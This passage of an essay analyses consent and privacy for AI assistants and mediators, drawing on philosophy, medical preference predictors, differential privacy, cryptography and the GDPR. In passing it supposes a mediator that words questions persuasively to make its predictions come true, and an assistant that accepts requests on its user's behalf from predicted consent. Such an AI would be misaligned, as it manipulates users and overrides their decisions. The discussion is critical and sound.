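If the assistant asked Ana to approve every step, she could face many requests, because one instruction can set off a long chain of interdependent actions (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*). Suppose it sends her 60 requests a day, and she would refuse one in 300 if she thought about it. If reading each one properly takes 20 seconds, she would spend 20 minutes a day to catch one bad request every five days. Most people would soon click "approve" without reading, and would approve the bad requests too.

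This is a moral problem as well as a nuisance. A person who consents to an act normally takes on some of the actor's responsibility for it, which is fair only if she had a real opportunity to decide. If Ana approves the letter to Ben by reflex, the log records her approval, and the supplier can blame her for a mistake that its design made likely. Jenkins and colleagues hold that effective human oversight requires the power and authority to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, and procedures for dealing with problems. An "approve" button gives Ana the power to stop a step, but it doesn't help her understand what she is approving.

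Maurice Sikkink, chief technology officer of the analytics company Stormly, told ITPro that a consent popup at every intermediate step "would make agents almost pointless". He would rather keep the agent within a clear boundary and make sure people can reconstruct what it did. This works well for reversible steps, but a reconstruction would come too late for the letter. A better rule would be for the assistant to ask when an act is hard to undo, reaches someone new or serves a new purpose. Ana might then get three or four questions a week, few enough for her to read.

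### If the system knows she would say yes

A mediator with full knowledge would know Ana's answer to every question before asking it. It could rely on predicted consent instead of interrupting her.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this as hypothetical consent, the consent someone would give under certain conditions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised the classic objection in 1973 against John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice by asking what people would agree to in an imagined situation. In Enoch's paraphrase, hypothetical consent is "no consent at all", rather than a pale form of actual consent. Consent, like any power, has its effect only when someone exercises it, just as a runner who would have won a race gets no medal if she never entered it. So Ana has not consented, even if the mediator is certain that she would.

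A further objection is that hypothetical consent does no work of its own. Enoch sets it out as an argument from transitivity:

1. Suppose an act is permissible because the person would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of certain reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of another, and that because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the act is permissible because of those reasons, and her hypothetical consent adds nothing.

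If this is right, when a mediator defends its letter by saying Ana would have agreed, its defense really rests on its own view of why the partnership would be good for her.

Enoch nevertheless thinks hypothetical consent sometimes matters. He imagines two unconscious patients who each need a blood transfusion to survive. One would accept it, and the other, a Christian Scientist, would refuse it on religious grounds. Neither has said anything, and survival would be equally good for both, yet giving the transfusion to the Christian Scientist is more troubling. Enoch accepts the first four steps of the transitivity argument, except for the claim that hypothetical consent adds nothing. The first patient might agree because she fears death, loves her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which, because the fact that she would agree permits the treatment,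 whatever her reason. Similarly, a chemist can explain something by saying that a substance is soluble in water, even though different physical structures can make a substance soluble.

A third patient would refuse the transfusion only because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks a doctor may treat him while he is unconscious, because the patient sees his fear as something to overcome, whereas the Christian Scientist's faith is part of who she is. So it matters how deeply a person is committed to their predicted answer, as well as what that answer is.

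Enoch uses such cases to separate two concerns that actual consent can meet. Nonalienation means that a person's life fits her deep commitments. Sovereignty means that certain decisions are hers to make, whatever she decides. If Enoch's daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health, she overrides a decision that is his to make, though she threatens none of his deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can help with nonalienation, but it cannot satisfy sovereignty, which requires respecting the decision a person actually makes.

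This gives a fairly clear answer about the letter. Whether to approach Ben is Ana's decision, and she is awake and easy to reach, so a forecast cannot replace her decision, even if the letter fits her deepest commitments perfectly. The mediator may still use the forecast to choose what to suggest to her.

Asking seems unnecessary in some small matters. Enoch credits the philosopher Tom Dougherty with the example of gently touching a sleeping train passenger to wake him at the last stop. Similarly, few people would want an assistant to ask before correcting each misspelt name. But Japa Pallikkathayil describes a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked, but would resent someone's borrowing it without asking. A borrower who correctly predicts that he would say yes, and so doesn't ask, still treats him badly, even though the matter is small. A mediator would therefore at least have to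 predict whether Ana would mind not being asked, as well as whether she would agree. It could more simply ask her once which kinds of thing it may do without checking, and her answer would be actual consent to those types of act.

### Patients who cannot answer

The best-developed example of predicted consent is in medicine. When an adult patient cannot decide, doctors in many countries turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. This standard is called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that this is what should happen.

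Relatives often misjudge which treatments a patient would want. Researchers have tested this by asking people what they would choose in imaginary situations and separately asking their surrogates to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, which found that surrogates were wrong roughly a third of the time. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) add in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best, which is when their opinion matters most.

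In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that the predictor would use large surveys to find how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, education and religion, then estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics replied that a patient's own values and reasons should guide her care, regardless of what similar people prefer.

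Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing a personalised version of the predictor. It would be a large language model trained further on material from one person, such as emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The original predictor might indicate that most young women like her would refuse it. The personalised one might predict from her own writing that she would want it, and might also estimate how certain she would be and how she would like others to make the decision.

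The proposed system was still untested in April 2026, but simpler predictors exist. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction (2025)* used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another information likely to be in health records, and a third richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners. The highest average accuracy was 70.6%. The comparison with partners is more informative than this percentage, because a model that always guessed the most common answer might also score well.

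Researchers planning a resuscitation predictor asked on BMJ's medical-ethics blog whether it should predict the instruction in a patient's file or the one the patient would have wanted. Nobody can check the second prediction by asking an incapacitated patient, and a patient who recovers may have changed her mind. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that relatives' guesses have the same problem, so researchers should compare the methods on people who can still answer.

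They also answer the complaint that people's social media posts show only the version of themselves they want others to see. Other sources are available, and patients could choose beforehand which ones the system may use. Starke and Jox, who helped to develop the Swiss predictor, raise the more worrying objection that a personalised language model might fall back on the opinions most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that experiments can investigate. It would be dangerous in a hospital, though, because the model could express a common opinion in the patient's own style and the family might not notice.

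Patients and surrogates may also disagree about who should control the predictor. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should decide how to use it. Earp and colleagues' original proposal cites research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know their preferences. Hospitals could settle many such disagreements by asking people, while they are well, whether they want a predictor and how much weight it should have. Those who said yes would have actually consented to the method, though their treatment choice would still be predicted.

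This case is special because S is incapacitated. Nobody can ask her what she wants, the decision cannot wait indefinitely, and someone else will make it with or without the predictor. The alternatives to the predictor are therefore her husband's guess and her parents' guess, and an accuracy of 70% may be an improvement on those. Ana, however, can answer for herself. Even a perfect predictor could only match her answer, and using one without asking her would take the decision away from her.

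The boundary may not hold in practice. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" under development that would help people relate their priorities to difficult medical choices. This could make conversations with doctors much more useful, but a busy hospital that already has a good prediction of a patient's preferences might also be tempted to shorten those conversations.

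### Collecting the answer and shaping it

Asking people what they want can change what they want. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an agent to make care decisions for them over five rounds of scenarios, and nine of them revised at least one preference. One cut the settings for both pain and cost from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario, explaining that resuscitation would be a burdensome way to prolong life. The scenarios may have helped these people discover what they already wanted or given them new preferences. To tell the difference, researchers could give similar people different scenarios and see whether they ended up wanting different things.

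The problem is worse if the system benefits from a particular answer. Suppose a mediator predicts that all 100 users will agree to a proposal, but only 70 would agree if asked neutrally. It words the question more persuasively for the other 30, and 25 of them agree. The mediator then records 95 correct predictions out of 100, and its owner could cite this accuracy as a reason to stop asking users. But 25 of those predictions came true only because of the persuasive wording.

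Over a longer period, the mediator could change what Ana wants as well as what she says. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) starts from the idea that consent is extremely important but often suspicious. One reason for suspicion is adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the options they have. If the mediator shows Ana only cautious careers for ten years, she may come to value caution and sincerely refuse to found a company. Her refusal would then fit her deep commitments. Such influence therefore also weakens the case for hypothetical consent in its most legitimate use, where nonalienation is at stake.

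Some precautions would help. Someone other than the mediator's owner could write the questions, and researchers could test the mediator's forecasts only on people it had not yet tried to influence. Ana could also record what she wanted before she started using it and compare that with what she wants later. These precautions would do little for someone who had used the same mediator since childhood.

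### When one agent says yes to another

An agent can also consent without its user's involvement when it deals with other software, as agents increasingly do. *Anumati (2026)* describes how an agent that calls on another service commits its user to that service's terms. In the United States, a contract formed this way can bind the user even if she doesn't know about it. The service may also change its terms later while the agent continues under the old ones.

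An agent has no moral power of its own to consent for Ana, even if the law holds her to what it accepts. It can pass on consent she has given, or apply a rule she has set, such as accepting any free trial that doesn't ask for a bank card. Now suppose Ana's assistant asks Ben's assistant whether he would discuss a company and share his finances. Ben's assistant predicts that he would agree and replies "yes", so the log contains a request and an acceptance even though neither Ana nor Ben has decided anything.

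*Overlaying Governance* proposes depth-bounded delegation, in which agents can pass authority along only a fixed number of times. The limit prevents endless delegation, but the exchange above needs only two assistants. An agent that receives a request for consent should answer only on the basis of a decision its user has made, and otherwise ask the user.

Suppose Ben doesn't use an assistant. Ana cannot consent for him, however broad her own grant is, because only he can waive his claims. But her assistant doesn't need his permission for everything that affects him. Ana may write to a colleague without asking first, so the assistant may deliver a letter that she has approved. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* suggests a useful limit: whatever would constrain the user should also constrain her agent. Ana could not accept a meeting on Ben's behalf, so her assistant can't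 either.

A mediator that represents both of them needs both to agree. Cheong and colleagues explain that American agency law requires anyone who acts for several people to have the informed consent of all of them. Software can enforce a similar rule through what *Overlaying Governance* calls group delegation, which is valid only when several people approve, for example three out of five. A majority might be enough to move a shared meeting, but not to disclose Ben's debts, because the other four have no authority to waive his confidentiality.

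When users join, a mediator can ask which kinds of proposal they want to hear, so that a later request doesn't reveal Ana's interest. It can't do this with someone who never joins. If Ben has never heard of the mediator, his silence doesn't count as agreement, because he doesn't know there is anything to refuse.

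## What may the system know and reveal about each person?

A mediator can learn about Ben from other people's messages even if he has never agreed to anything, and it can infer facts that nobody has told it. Consent alone therefore cannot settle what the mediator may do with this information. Deciding that also requires an account of which flows of information wrong a person.

### The five parameters of a flow

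Contextual integrity is the most developed account of this kind. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, built it on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life consists of separate spheres. She argued that anyone who gathers or passes on information should follow the norms of the context it belongs to. Her later article, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), describes every information flow by five parameters: the sender, recipient, subject, type of information and condition of transmission. The condition might be that the subject consents, that the recipient keeps the information confidential, that the law requires disclosure, or that each side shares information with the other.

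Here are three flows of the same fact about Ben:

| Parameter | Ben applies for a loan | Ben and Ana negotiate | The mediator warns Ana early |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender** | Ben | Ben | The mediator |
| **Recipient** | His bank | Ana, as a prospective partner | Ana, as a colleague |
| **Subject** | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| **Type** | Debts | Debts | Debts |
| **Condition** | In confidence | In exchange for a statement of hers | Without his knowledge |

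*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) explains that changing even one parameter of an information flow creates a different flow, which needs its own justification. The bank's right to know about the debts therefore doesn't help justify the mediator telling Ana. Even Ana's position changes when she goes from colleague to prospective partner.

A flow that breaks an established norm is suspect, but it may still be justified. Nissenbaum would next consider the interests of the people affected, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the context. Medical confidentiality, for example, protects public health as well as the individual patient, because it keeps people willing to confide in their doctors. Protecting public health can also justify telling officials about an infection against the patient's wishes. A business partnership works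 better if each partner can judge the risks. This favours disclosing Ben's debts to Ana once they are negotiating, but his colleagues don't need to know about them to share an office with him.

### Secrecy, control and context

One older, simpler account treats privacy as secrecy, so a person loses some whenever anyone learns something about them. Another treats privacy as control. *The right to privacy unveiled* lists Alan Westin and Charles Fried among those who think the right to privacy is a right to control information about oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Ruth Gavison and others the related view that the value of privacy lies in controlling other people's access to us.

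The accounts disagree about Ben's debts:

| What happens | Secrecy | Control | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben tells his bank | He loses privacy | He loses none, because he chose to tell it | No violation, because lenders need to know |
| A court makes the bank disclose the debts in Ben's divorce | He loses privacy | He loses privacy | No violation, if the order is proper |
| The mediator tells Ana under a clause Ben accepted when he joined | He loses privacy | He loses none, if his consent was valid | Probably a violation, because colleagues don't normally learn this |

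Defining privacy as secrecy is too crude for a mediator because it treats the bank and Ana alike. Nissenbaum adds that it makes privacy look like an obstacle to everything useful, since almost every useful service needs some information. Defining privacy as control fits ordinary intuitions better, but in the third case it makes the answer depend entirely on a clause Ben may barely have read. Contextual integrity treats consent as one possible condition for sharing information, which may not be enough.

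Control does matter, though. If Ben decides to tell Ana about his debts over lunch, he violates nobody's privacy, even if colleagues seldom discuss such things. Contextual integrity can allow for this by treating a person's choice to share their own information as enough in friendly conversation, but a defender of control could fairly reply that control then explains why the disclosure is acceptable.

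The norms are also hard to identify when the technology is new. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) describes the usual method as finding an older context that resembles the new one. Scholars have compared search engines to public libraries, for example. A mediator resembles a matchmaker, who may drop hints, but also a solicitor, who must keep quiet, and a credit agency, which sells reports. Each comparison implies a different rule about revealing debts. Diamantis predicts that if courts adopted the theory, companies with more money and experience would usually win arguments over which comparison to use, and less privacy would be protected. He doesn't offer a better theory. His objection is strongest when the comparison is chosen after a dispute has begun, so a mediator's designers could partly answer it by publishing their norms beforehand.

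The five parameters also have a gap. Suppose the mediator never mentions Ben's debts to anyone but quietly ranks him last among Ana's possible partners. No information about the debts reaches her, so the parameters can describe only how the mediator got that information. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for how information is used, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. The case for it is especially strong with a mediator, which can act on facts it never reveals.

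### Facts that nobody told the system

The mediator may be able to infer that Ben is short of money without seeing his bank statements. He has sold his car, started bringing lunch from home and taken a weekend job, and someone who knew all three facts could guess why. Nissenbaum compares such reasoning to a food chain, in which more revealing data feeds on less revealing data. She retells a story of Gavison's in which a priest at a party says that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. Another man later mentions that he was the first person to confess to the priest. A guest who hears both remarks can work out that this man is the murderer, though neither remark is enough alone.

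Nissenbaum rejects the assumption, common among companies, that if they may hold some data, they may draw any conclusion from it. People who accept that a shop records their purchases may still object when it infers from those records that a customer is pregnant, as the American retailer Target did. In her view, the norms for health information apply to a conclusion about someone's health, even one drawn from shopping data. She thinks a sensitive conclusion can even justify stricter rules for the data that led to it.

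By this standard, the mediator should treat its conclusion about Ben's debts as if the information had come from his bank. This holds even if a colleague would do nothing wrong by drawing the same conclusion from the car, the lunches and the weekend job. A colleague usually sees only a few clues, whereas the mediator combines clues from parts of Ben's life that he keeps separate. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites work showing that what a language model can infer about someone accumulates over repeated conversations.

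A ban on inferring certain facts about people would be hard to enforce, because a system can sort people by patterns in their behaviour without labelling those patterns. For example, if Ben has debts, the system could steer Ana away from everyone who behaves like him without ever recording that he has them. An auditor would have to test how the system treats people with debts, because searching its files for the word "debts" would find nothing.

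Other people can also infer private information from the mediator's own messages. If Ben's assistant asks a conference organiser whether he can pay in instalments, the organiser may guess that he has debts, even though the assistant hasn't mentioned them. *InferPriv* (2026) tested five leading models and found that such clues revealed substantially more than direct statements did, even when the models had instructions to protect privacy.

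### Facts that other people reveal

Ben's own caution only partly protects his privacy, because other people's data can also reveal facts about him. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent et al., 2026) describes two sources of this interdependent privacy, both taken from earlier work. Some data is directly about several people, such as a group photograph, a shared calendar or a message from Ben's sister saying she has lent him money again. Other data is about one person but correlates with facts about another, because relatives share genes and friends tend to resemble each other.

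Shared data is awkward for the control account. Ben's sister has a claim to control what others learn about her loan, and Ben has a claim to control what they learn about his debts, but the same information reveals both. Hussain and colleagues adapt the five parameters by distinguishing a primary subject from secondary subjects, who may not know that anyone is sharing the data. This distinction makes the mediator count Ben as someone affected when his sister grants it access to her messages, though it doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail.

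Other people's disclosures can expose Ben even if they never mention him. Suppose 20 of 100 prospective founders have debts, and founders may choose whether to publish a statement of what they owe. If 70 of the 80 without debts publish one and nobody with debts does, 20 of the 30 founders who publish nothing have debts. If Ben is one of those 30, Ana's estimate of the chance that he has debts rises from 20% to 67%. A mediator that displays such statements could reduce this effect by showing them only to people who are already negotiating.

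### What Ana learns from silence

Advice also reveals information, as does its absence. If Ana is interested in Ben and knows that the mediator announces a match only when both are interested, she can infer from silence that he isn't. If she isn't interested, she learns nothing from silence, because there would be no announcement whatever Ben wanted.

The mediator could give Ben some deniability by withholding a share of matches at random. Say that Ana initially puts the chance that he is interested at 0.3, and that the mediator stays silent about one match in five. Silence can then mean either that Ben is interested and the mediator withheld the match, which has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or that he isn't interested, which has probability 0.7. After hearing nothing, Ana should put the chance that he is interested at

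0.06 / (0.06 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08.

Without the withheld matches it would be zero. More deniability costs more matches:

| Share of matches withheld | Chance that Ben is interested, given silence | Matches lost per 100 interested people like Ana |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| One in five | 8% | 6 |
| Half | 18% | 15 |
| Four in five | 26% | 24 |
| All | 30% | 30 |

This serves both of them poorly, because it loses six of the 30 possible partnerships and still leaves Ana 92% sure that Ben said no. The mediator would have to stop announcing matches to hide Ben's answer completely.

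Delaying announcements limits what Ana can infer from silence for a while, and it loses no matches unless somebody changes their mind while waiting. If the mediator announces each match at a random moment over the following ten months, a month of silence lowers Ana's estimate only from 30% to about 28%, and five months lower it to 18%. After ten months, she knows the answer.

If the mediator relies on what people tell it, none of this stops Ana from falsely claiming to be interested in Ben just to find out whether he is interested in her. A mediator with full knowledge would know the claim was false. A real one could discourage such claims by letting each person name only a few colleagues, so that a false claim uses up a place Ana might want for someone else.

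### Joint differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a precise way to limit such leaks. It requires that changing one person's data have only a small effect on the probability of any output. Systems usually achieve this by adding random noise to their calculations.

That requirement is too strict for advice, because good advice to Ana must depend heavily on facts about Ana. Joint differential privacy therefore exempts what the mediator tells her. It requires only that her data have little effect on what the mediator tells everyone else, taken together. *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, by Michael Kearns and colleagues, defines it as follows. Let M be the mediator, tᵢ what participant i reports, tᵢ′ anything else she could have reported (including nothing), and t₋ᵢ everyone else's reports. Then for every participant i, all such reports,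 and every set B of possible recommendations to the others,

P[M(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ)₋ᵢ ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · P[M(tᵢ′, t₋ᵢ)₋ᵢ ∈ B] + δ.

The subscript −i after M means the participant's own recommendation is left out. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much her report can change the probabilities, and δ (delta) allows for a small chance that the limit fails. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, her report can change any probability by a factor of at most about 1.11. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that Ben had debts would put it between 28% and 32% after seeing every recommendation except Ben's own. This holds even if all the other participants pool what they have heard.

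The matching rule fails this test badly. The mediator announces a match to an interested Ana 80% of the time if Ben is interested and never if he isn't, so δ would have to be at least 0.8. To satisfy ε = 0.1 with δ at zero, the mediator could at best suggest a partnership 52.5% of the time when Ben is interested and 47.5% when he isn't, which is little better for Ana than a coin toss. A mediator cannot hide a fact about one person when that fact is the useful part of its advice to another.

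*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) connects differential privacy guarantees to Nissenbaum's theory by treating them as properties of how information is transmitted. Under this approach, a noisy total that includes Ben's debts is a different information flow from a list that names him, so a norm could permit the total and forbid the list.

### Why the guarantee needs a crowd

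With many participants, the mediator can often give good advice without revealing much about anyone. For example, a navigation app may recommend routes to thousands of drivers. Ana needs to know roughly how busy each road will be, but not where Ben is going. Adding or removing 50 imaginary cars at random barely changes the forecast for a road with 5,000 cars, and it hides whether Ben is on that road. On a lane with two cars, the same change would make the forecast useless.

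*Robust Mediators in Large Games* turns this idea into a method. The mediator collects everyone's destination and simulates the drivers choosing routes in turn. Each simulated driver sees only noisy counts of the cars on each road and switches if another route looks substantially faster. When the switching stops, the mediator recommends to each real driver the last route their simulated driver chose. Ben's destination can affect Ana's recommendation only through the noisy counts. One car barely slows anyone else down, so each simulated driver switches only a limited number of times, which keeps the necessary noise small.

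Privacy also gives people less reason to lie. Without it, Ana might claim a false destination so that the mediator routes other drivers away from the road she wants. Under joint differential privacy, her report has almost no effect on their routes, so she gains almost nothing by lying. She also has little reason to stay out, since others learn almost nothing about her if she joins.

The weak mediator described earlier must accept whatever people report. The paper also studies strong mediators, which likewise only make suggestions but can verify the reports of those who opt in, as an organ-matching service can test blood types. A mediator with full knowledge would count as strong, because it could detect any false report. The paper proves that a strong mediator exists for every large game, meaning one with many players where each player's move has at most a small effect on anyone else's payoff.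 For weak mediators, it proves existence only for congestion games, such as traffic, where a player's payoff depends on how many others choose the same thing.

The guarantee is that if everyone else joins, reports honestly and follows the advice, no one can gain more than a small amount by doing anything else, whatever the others' circumstances turn out to be. This amount is at most

η + U(ε + δ + β),

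where η (eta) is the most that anyone could gain by disobeying the recommendations if the method works as intended, β (beta) is the chance that it doesn't, and U is the largest possible payoff. More noise makes ε smaller but η larger, so the mediator has to balance them. At the best balance, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the number of players. Halving it therefore takes about 16 times as many people.

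Verification matters because joint differential privacy doesn't limit what a person learns from her own advice. In a simplified version of the paper's example, the mediator sends Ben to the beach or the mountains at random. Ana gets half a point for going to the beach and another point for being where Ben is. If she truthfully says she likes company, the mediator sends her to the beach, and she gets 1 point on average. If she claims she wants to avoid Ben, it sends her wherever he isn't going. She then does the opposite, meets him every time and averages 1.25. Her lie doesn't affect Ben's recommendation, so the privacy guarantee holds perfectly, but the lie lets her find out where he will be. The paper's weak mediators avoid this by recommending an approximate Nash equilibrium without randomized moves, where knowing the others' moves gives a player little reason to change her own.

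The paper proves that, in general, a method with this kind of privacy cannot reduce η much below 1/√(n log n) for n players. The paper's own method guarantees only some approximate equilibrium, which may not be a good one. Its privacy guarantee protects players from each other but not from the mediator, which sees every report.

### Replacing the mediator with cryptography

The mediator doesn't always need to see the reports. In 1989, the cryptographer Bert den Boer described a card trick that lets two people find out whether they are both interested in each other without a matchmaker. Ana and Ben each take one heart and one club, and they put a fifth card, a heart, face down between them. Each then places their two cards face down beside it, with the heart next to the middle card if they want the partnership and the club next to it if they don't.

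If both say yes, the row is club, heart, heart, heart, club. They gather the cards in order and take turns cutting the pack until neither knows where the row began. Then they lay the cards out in a circle, face up. The two clubs are next to each other only if both said yes. The other three combinations of answers all produce the same circle, with the clubs apart, so someone who said no cannot tell what the other person said.

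Secure computation does the same for much more complicated calculations. Participants' computers exchange encrypted or divided data, and each participant receives only their own result. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin, 2000) showed that two players can use this technique to replace the mediator that recommends a correlated equilibrium. In Chicken, the founders' computers could jointly draw one of the three outcomes and show each founder only their own move.

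Ana might receive her instruction first and disconnect before Ben gets his. To deter this, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin have the other player respond with the move that limits the quitter's payoff most. In Chicken, Ben would insist, leaving Ana with at most 2. If she stays and follows her instruction, she expects 4 when told to yield and 7 when told to insist, so she has no reason to quit. The paper's solution covers two players, and larger groups also have to deal with members who collude.

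Secure computation also requires encryption that is too hard to break and software that the participants trust. It guarantees a correct calculation from the answers people give, but it cannot make them answer honestly. People also have to take part, which is a problem for Ana, because inviting Ben to play the card game would reveal her interest before the game began. The firm could avoid this by having everyone's software routinely run the comparison with every colleague.

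No protocol can hide what its output implies. If Ana said yes and the clubs are apart, she knows that Ben said no, as she would with a mediator that never withholds matches. Repeated questions can reveal more. Suppose a protocol lets her check whether Ben owes more than an amount she chooses. If he owes less than £100,000, she can work out his debt to within £100 in ten questions by halving the range each time, without seeing his bank statement.

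So the mediator needs far less than full knowledge for many tasks. A match requires one yes or no from each person, and a route requires a destination. But cryptography can combine only the information that participants supply. Unlike the card trick, a mediator with full knowledge might notice that Ana and Ben would work well together before either had thought of it.

### Collecting less or keeping it on the device

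Data minimisation, which European data protection law requires of companies, means collecting only what a task needs and deleting it afterwards. A mediator that arranges matches this way would ask for a list of acceptable partners and would not read anyone's letters. No one, including a hacker or the mediator's owner, could then get the letters from it. But it couldn't warn Ana about debts it doesn't know about. Minimisation also doesn't prevent inference from the data that remains, as the car and the packed lunches show.

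If the system processes data on Ana's own phone, it can read much more without the supplier ever receiving the data. This protects Ben less than Ana, because his messages are on her phone and an assistant there could tell her what they imply about his finances. An attacker who hijacks the assistant could also make it send the messages elsewhere. Because a match depends on information from two people, their devices have to communicate, either through a server or by secure computation.

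The methods can work together. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (Xu and Li, 2026) mentions a tool that uses a small language model to redact a user's prompts to ChatGPT, so that the larger system receives only what it needs. Ana's phone could read her messages, keep its conclusions on the device and send only a yes or no to the matching protocol. Ben's own device is also the best place to process information about his debts. It could draft a statement for him to check, and he could decide whether to send it when he and Ana negotiate.

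People seem more interested in managing what they have already disclosed than in preventing disclosure. Xu and Li showed 116 people in the United States nine ideas for AI agents that would manage their privacy, and the three most popular all dealt with information that users had already shared. Such an agent could delete Ben's old posts about money, but it would have to search everything he had posted to find them, and it couldn't make Ana forget one she had already read.

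## Which laws bind a system that advises people or acts for them?

A supplier can choose to keep Ana's messages on her phone or encrypt her answers, but the law determines whether it must take such measures. The European Union (EU) has no statute specifically on mediators, so a system that advises people or acts for them falls under several laws that legislators wrote for other purposes. One covers personal data, others cover manipulation and online platforms, and contract law covers the agreements the system makes.

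Suppose Ana and Ben live in the EU and a company supplies their mediator. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and has no exception for systems that are always right. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and limited to what a stated purpose needs. A mediator with full knowledge would meet the accuracy requirement but almost certainly break the limit, because it would hold far more data than any stated purpose needs.

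### Who is responsible?

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data (Article 4(7)). For a consumer product this is normally the supplier, which decides what the mediator reads, how long it keeps the results and whether it trains new models on them. If Ana's employer bought the mediator and directed its use, the employer would be the controller and the supplier would be a processor, working on the employer's instructions. The supplier would become a controller if it used the data for its own purposes.

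Whether the GDPR applies to Ana herself depends on what she uses the assistant for. Article 2 exempts individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book. The EU's Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that the exemption did not cover a Swedish parish volunteer who wrote about her colleagues on a public web page. The GDPR's preamble adds that the activity must have no connection with professional or commercial life. Ana would be exempt when using the assistant to plan a dinner with Ben, but probably not when using it to investigate him as a business partner, and she might then be a controller too. The exemption does not cover the supplier in either case, because the preamble excludes companies that provide the means for other people's household activities.

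### Ana's consent does not cover Ben

A controller needs at least one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. When the mediator reads Ana's mailbox, the controller needs one for her data and one for Ben's.

| Lawful basis | Ana's data | Ben's data |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Available if she validly agrees | Only Ben can give it |
| Contract | Covers what the service she ordered requires | Available only if Ben is a party, or asked for steps towards a contract |
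| Legal obligation | Rare | Rare, for example a court order |
| Vital interests | Emergencies | Emergencies, including danger to someone else's life |
| Public task | Not normally open to a private company | Not normally open to a private company |
| Legitimate interests | Possible, after weighing her interests | Possible, after weighing his |

Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the wishes of the data subject, the person the data is about. When Ana clicks "allow access to my mailbox", she indicates her own wishes. Her click has some legal effect because many of the messages are about her as well as Ben. But it provides no basis for processing what the messages reveal about Ben.

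Predicted consent also fails the definition in Article 4(11). The moral conditions of consent leave room for argument about what a person would have agreed to, but the article requires a statement or a clear affirmative act, and a prediction is neither. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice rejected even a pre-ticked box as consent, because a user who leaves it ticked may not have noticed it. A mediator that could predict Ben's answer with certainty would still have to get that answer from him.

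Article 7 adds that the controller must be able to prove consent, must keep the request separate from other terms, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. The clause about business partners that Ben accepted when he joined would be hard to reconcile with these conditions. The preamble also casts doubt on whether consent is free when one side has much more power than the other. This is a problem if Ben's employer runs the mediator, because employees can seldom refuse their employer comfortably.

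The supplier will usually have to rely on legitimate interests to process data about people who never signed up. This basis applies only if someone has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the other person's interests and rights do not outweigh it. Ana's wish to find a business partner can count, since the interest may belong to a third party. Storing Ben's address to deliver her invitation easily passes the other two tests. Searching three years of his messages for signs of debt probably fails both. It is unnecessary because Ana could ask him, and his interests probably outweigh hers because few people expect a colleague to investigate them with software.

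The Court of Justice made a similar point about necessity in a 2024 case about the Dutch lawn tennis association, which had sold members' details to sponsors. The Court accepted that a commercial interest could be legitimate, but noted that the association could have told its members and asked them first. A mediator that can easily reach Ben could likewise tell him and ask him first.

### Telling Ben what the mediator knows

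Data protection law also gives Ben a right to learn that the mediator holds his data, which can expose Ana. When a controller gets someone's data from another source, Article 14 requires it to tell that person what kinds of data it holds, why, and where the data came from. It must do so within a month, or sooner if it contacts the person or passes the data on. Applied literally, this would require the mediator to tell Ben, soon after reading Ana's mailbox, that it was assessing him as a business partner.

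One of the exceptions applies where telling the person would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. The supplier could argue that early notice would defeat the purpose of a discreet introduction. That argument is reasonable for a short delay while Ana decides, but weak if the mediator kept a file on Ben for years.

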